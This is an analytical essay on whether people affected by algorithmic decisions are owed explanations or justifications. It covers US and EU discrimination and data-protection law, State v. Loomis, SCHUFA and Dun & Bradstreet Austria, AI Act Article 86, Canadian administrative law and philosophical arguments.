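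Courts don't always need proof of a bad motive. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who tried alcohol cases received $12 in costs if he convicted the defendant and nothing if he didn't. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction and said the defendant had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal* (2009), a coal executive had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge, who later voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The Court ruled that the judge should have stepped aside because of the risk of bias, without finding that he was actually biased. A similar rule for AI might bar a vendor with a stake in the outcome, without requiring proof that its interests had affected a particular score.

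### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In a disparate-treatment claim under US discrimination law, a person argues that someone treated them worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, so the court has to determine the decision-maker's actual reason. Employment cases often follow a sequence that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer states a legitimate reason, and the applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext. Under a 1991 statute, an employer is liable if race was one of its motives. If it would have rejected the applicant anyway, it is still liable, but the applicant can recover less.

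A disparate-impact claim targets a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against it without finding any intent to discriminate. In such cases, courts ask whether the employer can justify the practice and, if so, whether another practice would serve its needs with less harm.

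European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. In a 2015 case, an electricity company had installed its meters six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and less than two metres high elsewhere. The company said that people in the district had tampered with meters. The EU's Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnicity. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, unless the company showed that the practice was necessary and proportionate.

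Suppose the loan applicant belongs to an ethnic minority concentrated in one postcode, and the bank's model uses postcodes. To prove disparate treatment, the applicant would need evidence about the people at the bank, such as an email in which a manager proposed using postcodes to keep minority borrowers out. Finding a borrower from another postcode who had the same income and defaults and got the loan would help, but it would show only that the postcode mattered, not why the bank used it. If the developers had included postcodes only because they improved the predictions, the claim would probably fail.

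The applicant would not need the email to prove disparate impact. Suppose the bank refuses 40% of minority applicants and 25% of others, but the same model retrained without postcodes would refuse 30% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 4, so postcodes account for most of it. The bank would then have to justify using them. Its case would be weak if dropping postcodes raised the default rate among its borrowers only from 5.0% to 5.1%, and much stronger if the rate rose to 9%. Even then, the applicant could suggest a substitute, such as a record of rent payments, that predicted default equally well and produced a smaller gap.

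A disparate impact claim also requires some explanation, because the applicant has to show what causes the gap. But it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which makes it better suited to a model that has none. It may do little for this applicant, because if the score without the postcode is still above 0.60, the applicant could prove that the practice is unlawful and still not get the loan.

The difference has already affected a case about AI. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than 100 employers that used its screening tools had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim.

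US federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, does not permit disparate-impact claims. The next month the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds.

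However, the president's order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so people can still bring their own claims in both areas. The Court has never decided whether they can bring disparate-impact claims under the credit statute. States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included its model's use of the average loan default rate at applicants' colleges, which the state said had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. If disparate impact is unavailable, an American borrower in the loan applicant's position would have to prove a motive.

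### Agencies that use AI

Government agencies must give reasons for their decisions, but they increasingly make those decisions with the help of models nobody can follow. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that US agencies can still meet their legal duties when they use such models. An agency that makes a decision about an individual must provide due process, which courts assess by weighing the person's interests, the risk of error and the burden of further safeguards. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can usually meet this requirement by disclosing the data it holds about the person, the model's error rate on test cases, and proof that the software ran correctly.

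Courts also check that an agency has not acted arbitrarily. Coglianese and Lehr say the agency therefore has to justify what the model predicts and how it trades off competing aims, then show that the model works and that officials use it as intended. It doesn't have to explain each output. They compare the model to a thermometer: an inspector who penalises a restaurant for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show only that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly. They add that if courts don't need to know what officials were thinking, they have little reason to worry about being unable to examine an algorithm's inner workings.

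The main example is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011). A federal agency listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered after a statistical model predicted a 26% chance of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had not explained why it chose this model out of 31 possible ones. The court upheld the listing. It noted that independent scientists had reviewed the model, that the agency had chosen the version that best fitted the observed decline, and that nobody had proposed a better method.

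This is good evidence that courts defer to agencies on technical forecasts, but the forecast was about a whole population, and a person who loses a disability benefit wants to know whether the agency was right about them. The thermometer comparison is also imperfect because a thermometer measures what the food rule is about, whereas a model may predict a proxy. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. Coglianese and Lehr's approach could still have exposed the problem, because it requires the agency to justify its choice of what to predict.

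A Houston case shows how much can depend on which legal claim is brought. The school district rated teachers with a secret algorithm that the teachers could not replicate. In 2017 a federal court rejected their argument that using the algorithm was irrational, as Coglianese and Lehr report. But the court let them pursue a separate claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no way to check their scores.

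Other legal scholars expect more from reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, making due process possible, respecting people as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Reasons improve decisions partly because people take more care over a decision they expect to defend. That expectation has no effect on a model, so attaching an explanation to its output does not improve the output. The paper concludes that explaining individual outputs to the public serves only the fourth purpose well, and that this is dangerous because such explanations can manipulate people into accepting a decision. Coglianese and Lehr's requirements would put some pressure on the officials who choose and test a model, but not on anyone when the model rejects a particular claim.

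Agencies may also be unable to give the reasons Coglianese and Lehr ask for. *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that agencies often buy AI tools from private companies, which makes it even harder for the public to know what the government is doing. Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, object that people can lose parole, credit or a job for reasons nobody can state. They consider this especially serious in government, because its decisions can be weighty and elected governments have special duties of accountability.

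### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on a vendor's secret algorithm is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The algorithm, COMPAS, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

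Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and argue that other information showed the score was wrong. This would have let him correct a mistaken entry, but not dispute how much each arrest counted.

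He also objected to the use of gender. The formula was secret, so the two sides could not agree on whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared him with other men. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge "actually relied on gender". It was looking for an actual reason, but only in the judge's thinking. If being male had raised the score, and the score had influenced the judge, gender would have affected the sentence without the judge ever considering it. (Loomis did not bring an equal-protection claim, which might have raised the issue more directly.)

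The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. The court thus accepted an independent justification for the sentence instead of an explanation of the score.

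A judge who has just read "high risk" could probably find other grounds in a long criminal record, and might sincerely believe in them even if the score had been decisive. As evidence that it had not been, the court relied on the sentencing judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned the tool. But the statement is a claim about what caused the sentence, made afterward by the judge whose decision was being challenged. At the original hearing, the judge had listed the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation.

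When Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) said that the trial court had considered the score but had not based the sentence on it. The Supreme Court declined, so the Wisconsin ruling stands. Judges could make a claim like the brief's easier to test by writing down a provisional sentence before they open the COMPAS report.

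## What current laws entitle people to be told

Eric Loomis could check the answers on his COMPAS report but could not find out how much each one counted. Someone in the European Union with a secret credit score can now demand more information than he could get. Most current rules require an explanation, but few explicitly require anyone to justify the result.

### Who has to explain a credit score

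The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

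These rights seem to depend on software making the final decision, but many lenders buy scores from another company and decide for themselves. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

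The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower definition of "decision" would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling also means that such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

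The running case is slightly different because the bank uses its own model. If software refuses the applicant based on the 0.80 score without human review, Article 22 plainly applies to the bank. If an officer reviews the score but almost never overrules it, the applicant could argue that the bank draws strongly on it too. The bank could reply that the Court was closing a gap in legal protection that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision, and that no such gap exists when one company does both.

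### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU turned to the content of the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

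An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency had to give her more information, and another court had to decide what information. The second court's expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check that this information was accurate, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

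The CJEU held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the agency can't meet its duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse to explain because the process is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain any difference between the favourable score it sent her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

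This is a right to an explanation, and the words "actually applied" require that explanation to be true. If the loan applicant's bank attributes its refusal to the low income when a postcode made the difference, its letter doesn't meet the requirement, however reasonable it sounds. Nor does a letter that a language model writes from the applicant's file and the bank's lending policy, unless it happens to describe what the scoring model did. Even a true counterfactual may reveal little. The bank could say that an income of 1,200 euros and a clean year would have secured the loan, but not mention that a different postcode would have too.

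The agency can't simply cite trade secrecy, as the makers of COMPAS did. It has to give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Giving the information to an authority or court also helps with verification, because an official can compare the explanation with the real formula even if the applicant never sees it.

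### The newer European rules

Lenders in the EU have a more specific duty under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. As Górski describes it, a consumer is entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view.

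The directive applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so the loan applicant would have this right even if an officer made the final decision. The lender again has to disclose an explanation, at least on the face of the text. But a directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so in a country that hasn't adopted the necessary legislation, the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR for now.

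Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers a wider range of decisions. It applies to decisions based on output from most kinds of high-risk system that the Act lists, including hiring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

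Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help April, the job applicant whom Herbert rejected after reading a system's recommendation, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The employer could argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply, since Herbert made the decision. Under Article 86, April could ask what the system recommended, how Herbert used it, and which facts about her mattered most. The wording doesn't require the employer to show that rejecting her was right.

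Article 86 probably adds nothing for the loan applicant. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone.

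An employer could still argue that April has to wait. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply in December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Every hiring system now in use was on the market before then. April could reply that the legislators listed the provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86. The text supports both arguments, so she has a right on paper but may struggle to enforce it before December 2027.

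### Whether an explanation includes a justification

Lawyers disagree about how much these European texts require. Under the narrowest readings, companies have to explain only the general logic of the system. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much weight factors carry across all cases. On that reading, the bank could tell the loan applicant that repayment history usually matters most without saying what mattered in their case. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, said that an explanation should also give the reasons for the individual result.

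*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leaves little room for the narrowest reading, since the Court referred to a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result of the decision. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them. (The press release isn't binding, and the corresponding passage in the judgment mentions only which data.)

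Górski's much broader reading also requires a legal justification. The bank would have to state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and explain how they justify the refusal. Gianclaudio Malgieri had argued similarly in *"Just" Algorithms* (2021) that a company must show why an automated decision is lawful and fair, as well as how it came about. Malgieri bases this mainly on the GDPR's general principles and the right to contest a decision.

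The wording gives this reading only modest support. Górski points out that the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the "significance and effects" of the processing as well as its logic. But the directive refers to effects *on the decision*, and a bank can describe those without defending the decision. For example, it could say, "The defaults raised your score by enough to cause the refusal." In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU used "principles" to mean the principles by which a system processes data, not moral or legal principles. It arrived at the word partly by comparing translations of "logic" in the GDPR, including the Polish *zasady*.

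Official guidelines on the GDPR come somewhat closer to what Górski wants. They advise companies to explain why they consider certain categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. A bank that followed this advice would have to explain why past defaults matter, which is part of a justification, but not why it refuses people at 0.60 instead of 0.85. The guidelines also describe the company's task as telling people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching the decision, so a company can disclose the criteria without the rationale.

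A better argument for the broad reading is based on purpose. The Court said that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can express their views and contest it. An applicant who knows only that the score was 0.80 and the limit 0.60 can correct an error in the data, but needs to know what the limit is for to argue that it is too strict. Górski's worry about lenders sending formulas and weights is a weaker argument, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already forbids companies from answering with a bare formula, and a clearer explanation would solve that problem without requiring lenders to justify their decisions.

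The law could also serve this purpose by requiring the justification later. The bank would first explain how the refusal came about and then have to answer any objection from the applicant. The right to contest would be worth little if the bank could simply reply "we have reviewed your case and our decision stands". That right seems a more natural place for a duty to justify than the phrase "logic involved", although Article 22 doesn't specify what a reply must contain.

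The GDPR requires companies to have a justification for how they use personal data, even if they don't have to send it to the applicant. Under Article 5, they must process the data lawfully and fairly, limit them to what is necessary, and be able to show that they have done so. This is the strongest support for Malgieri's argument, but Article 5 doesn't explicitly require companies to show this to the applicant. A data protection authority can demand the justification, but a consumer who reads only the refusal letter may never see it.

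The German statute at issue in SCHUFA gives a concrete example of such a requirement by setting standards for a justified score. Lenders may use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised method, and not if the data consist solely of addresses. The statute also restricts which unpaid debts can count. One route requires at least two written reminders, advance notice that a credit agency might take the debt into account, and no objection from the debtor. A disputed 30-euro phone bill would not count under that route, but it could under others, such as after a final court judgment. However, the CJEU noted that the referring court seriously doubted whether the statute was compatible with the GDPR.

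Górski describes the Berlin data protection authority as the first to require a justification for automated decisions. In 2023 that authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after it refused a credit card to a man with a high income and a good credit record, then gave him only general information about its scoring. The authority said that companies must give sound and comprehensible reasons for such decisions. The German verb it used, *begründen*, can mean either to give reasons or to justify. The bank's main failure was not telling the customer what had counted against him, which an explanation would have remedied. The case is therefore good evidence that the law requires more than general information, but it doesn't establish that companies must also justify their decisions.

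### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally require a lender that refuses a credit application to notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

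Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must explain its decision but doesn't have to justify it. The reasons it gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and it may not leave out a principal one. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

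The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons for a low score. They may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. Suppose a lender gives safer borrowers more points, and the averages are as follows.

| Factor | This applicant | People who just qualified | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 10 | 30 | 45 |
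| Income | 15 | 40 | 42 |

The applicant is 20 points short on repayment and 25 short on income when compared with people who just qualified, so income is listed first. When the comparison is with all applicants, the shortfalls are 35 and 27, so the repayment record is listed first. Both lists are accurate by their own method, but an applicant deciding what to improve would draw different advice from each.

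The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued two circulars about applying these rules to AI. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse a vague or missing reason by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that wasn't the actual reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The Bureau reportedly withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. That would remove its published interpretation but not change the statute or the regulation, which still require a lender with a black-box model to give specific and accurate reasons.

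A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people find errors. A lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must name the bureau and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. This information may be what the loan applicant needs most if the two defaults belong to someone else with the same name, although it neither explains nor justifies the refusal.

Colorado tried to extend similar duties beyond lending with a 2024 AI statute covering important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Someone who received an adverse decision was to learn the principal reasons, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had used. This information was also an explanation, although the statute also gave people chances to correct the data and appeal. The legislature postponed the statute and then re-enacted a revised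 version in 2026, so the 2024 wording is no longer a reliable guide to what people in Colorado can demand.

### A duty to justify in Canada

Canadian administrative law explicitly requires justification. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies living under false identities. Canada normally gives citizenship to anyone born there, except the children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of a foreign government. The official in charge of citizenship records decided that the exception covered spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate.

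The official explained clearly enough how she reached this result, but she did not address strong evidence that the exception was meant only for families with diplomatic privileges and immunities, which undercover spies don't have. The Court found her decision unreasonable, and Vavilov kept his citizenship. The Court held that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people it affects.

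A court applying *Vavilov* checks whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the facts and the law support it. Judges generally can't uphold a decision by supplying a missing argument themselves, a rule similar to the one in *Chenery* in the United States. Suppose a Canadian public agency refused the loan applicant and gave the score of 0.80 as its only reason. If the law required reasons, the agency would probably lose even if it could have defended the refusal well. Adding an accurate SHAP sum would not be enough, because the sum doesn't connect the score to the agency's legal powers or address the applicant's point about illness.

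The rule governs public decision-makers, so it does not bind a private bank, and not every public decision requires reasons. It also focuses on the reasons an official gives, so a well-argued rationalisation might satisfy it. The applicant would then need evidence of the real cause, which a right like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is better suited to provide.

### Two letters to the loan applicant

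Suppose the applicant lives in the EU, software refused the loan without review, and the applicant has asked for an explanation under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. The bank might reply as follows. (The score without the defaults is again invented.)

| Sentence in the European letter | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Our software refused your application because it estimated your risk of default at 80%, and our limit is 60%." | Explains |
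| "Two recorded defaults and your income of 900 euros a month raised the estimate, while your stable job lowered it." | Explains |
| "Without the two defaults, the estimate would have been 55% and we would have approved the loan." | Explains |
| "We take defaults into account because past borrowers who had them failed to repay more often." | Explains why the model uses them, and begins to justify it |
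| "Above 60%, we believe that a loan is likely to do the borrower more harm than good." | Justifies |
| "You can tell us your point of view, ask a member of staff to review the decision, and contest it." | Neither |

On a narrow reading, the bank could delete the sentence about harm and still comply, but on Górski's reading it would have to expand that sentence, because the sentence cites no legal or contractual provision.

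Now suppose that the same person applied to an American bank, which obtained the record of defaults from a credit bureau.

| Sentence in the American letter | What it does |
|---|---|
| "We are unable to approve your application." | Neither |
| "Our principal reasons were delinquent credit obligations with others and insufficient income for the amount requested." | Explains |
| "We used a report from Example Credit Bureau, which did not make this decision." | Explains where some of the data came from |
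| "You can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it." | Neither |
| "Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex." | Neither |

The last sentence names a standard, but the bank doesn't have to show that it met that standard. The word "insufficient" also sounds like a justification, but the letter gives no figure and no reason for treating this income as too low. An applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's defaults could tell from either letter where to start looking. An applicant who thinks the 60% limit is too strict could use the European letter to start arguing against it, but wouldn't learn from the American letter that the bank had a limit.

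## What institutions owe to the people they decide about

A refusal letter can be lawful even if it neither mentions nor defends the bank's cut-off. The applicant may still have a moral claim to more. Philosophers who defend such a claim disagree about whether the applicant is owed an explanation, a justification or something else.

### Acting on one's own behalf

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to improve its schools by identifying weak teachers, some of whom it dismissed. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) uses the case to introduce an argument that institutions owe people explanations.

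Vredenburgh's argument rests on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. People need this ability most in hierarchies they can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices, and lenders where people need credit to carry out their plans. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a protection is a right if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, works better than the alternatives, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

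Someone who wants a loan next year needs causal information, namely the rule the lender applies and what generally helps people satisfy it. To change the rule, or to dispute how the lender applied it, a person needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. This is a modest kind of justification, because the reasons don't have to be acceptable to every reasonable citizen. The paper therefore supports both duties, despite its title.

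Kyle Behm's experience shows why the reasons for a decision matter. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they could learn their score and still not recognise a bad reason for rejecting them, because nobody had told them what the test was supposed to reveal about their work.

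Vredenburgh doesn't think institutions usually owe people their motivating reasons or a detailed history of each decision. A general description of the rule is often enough, as it was with Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent notices demanding the repayment of welfare benefits. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and nothing in the next six, when they claimed benefits. The system would treat them as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including while they were on benefits, and calculate that they had a debt to repay. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the system had processed their own file.

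A general rule would help the loan applicant less if the two defaults belonged to someone else with the same name. The applicant, having never defaulted, would read that the bank counts recent defaults and assume that this had nothing to do with the refusal. To spot the error, the applicant has to know what was in the file and that it affected the decision. The interest in correcting mistakes therefore seems to support a somewhat more individual explanation than Vredenburgh asks for.

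Other philosophers reject a right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right, even when an official has made a specific decision about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people have good reason to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Researchers studying outcomes discovered that the hospital algorithm predicted cost instead of medical need. But one mixed-up credit file would not visibly change a bank's statistics, and the person it harms would still need to find out about the error.

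### Being owed a reason, and being owed consideration

Babic and colleagues think the important right is the right to a justification. On their view, the hospital owes Tom, the kidney patient, a morally acceptable reason for his place in the queue rather than a list of the features that influenced it.

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that even before anyone asks for reasons, decision-makers owe people consideration, both in how they handle evidence and in how they decide what to do. Grant and colleagues argue that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate this duty, and that such violations count heavily against using opaque systems.

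Suppose the loan applicant wrote to the bank about the illness that caused the missed payments, but the model had no input for illness and nobody read the letter. The bank ignored relevant evidence it already had. It could truthfully explain this omission, and might even find a good argument for refusing the loan anyway, but somebody would still have to go back and weigh the illness to give the applicant the consideration that was missing. For Grant and colleagues, an honest account of the decision is therefore valuable partly because it can reveal that the bank failed to consider something.

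### Answering to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community, rather than to the person affected. Computational systems let fewer people shape more lives, and Lazar holds that using such power for good ends isn't normally enough. The right people must also exercise it in the right way, and reasonably competent citizens must be able to establish that they do.

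To show why secrecy undermines authority, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer selects them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. You can't tell whether this person is a constable, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. If it doesn't, the town has failed to grant the constables authority, although it followed its own procedure.

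Lazar argues that a "mere justification" would not satisfy the public, because it could show that a decision was a good one but not how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. An unjustified decision may be the one that most needs explaining. This is the clearest argument for a separate duty to explain, though Lazar wants the explanation to cover the rules, the evidence and the value judgements built into a system's design, which people also need to judge whether the system is justified.

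This duty has two limits that matter to the loan applicant. First, the powerful must be able to explain their systems if called on, but they don't have to explain every decision. Second, Lazar's argument applies fully only to governments and to companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law. An ordinary bank exercises power only with the community's permission. It must still be able to show that it has permission to operate as it does, but the stricter procedural standards may not apply.

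Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that correct procedure leaves out what people most need to judge. When the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, it assigned A-level grades with an algorithm (not a machine-learning one) that used each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of its students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Pamuk argues that the system met Lazar's requirements because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public still objected that it favoured private schools.

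The government had defended the design as a way to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. That defence let people trace the pattern of grades to particular officials' choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Lazar could fairly reply that legitimate procedure was never meant to be enough, since power must also serve justified ends. But the case supports Pamuk's claim that officials should publicly defend a system's aims and its effects on different groups, in terms people can dispute.

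Pamuk also warns that an explanation without a justification can increase an institution's power over people. Suppose a child-protection agency tells parents that its algorithm would rate their child as safer if they moved house or entered treatment. With so much at stake, the parents have little choice but to comply, even though they can't ask whether moving would make the child any safer. A counterfactual from the bank is less drastic, but an applicant who takes a second job to reach 1,200 euros a month has also changed their life to meet a threshold that nobody has justified.

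### What people ask for

Research on what users want began with expert systems. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated auditing program with three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the program's steps, a justification gave the reasoning behind a step, and a strategy described the overall approach. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the conclusions the most. The sample was small, though, and auditors are professionals who want to know whether to rely on advice. Greater acceptance also doesn't show that the advice was sound.

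Biran and McKeown (2017) used a better measure in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* by testing whether people could correctly judge if a model's predictions were accurate. They generated short texts that related a prediction to knowledge of the subject, for readers with no training in machine learning. The texts helped people judge accuracy, and people found them more satisfying. Kolářová and Schmude object that such justifications only rationalise individual outputs and do not address the norms behind a system's use.

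*It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports one laboratory study with 19 participants and two online experiments with 325 and 65. Participants read about automated decisions on matters such as loans and insurance, along with one of four kinds of explanation: how much each factor had counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same categories. The kind of explanation affected how just the decision seemed mainly when participants saw several kinds and could compare them.

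All four are explanations, and none includes a reason to think the rule is a good one. Yet the participants' comments were largely about whether it was. They worried about arbitrary decisions, about judging one person by generalisations from others, and about the indignity of being judged that way. The results therefore give little reason to hope that a better-designed explanation would make people feel fairly treated, but the study didn't test whether a justification would.

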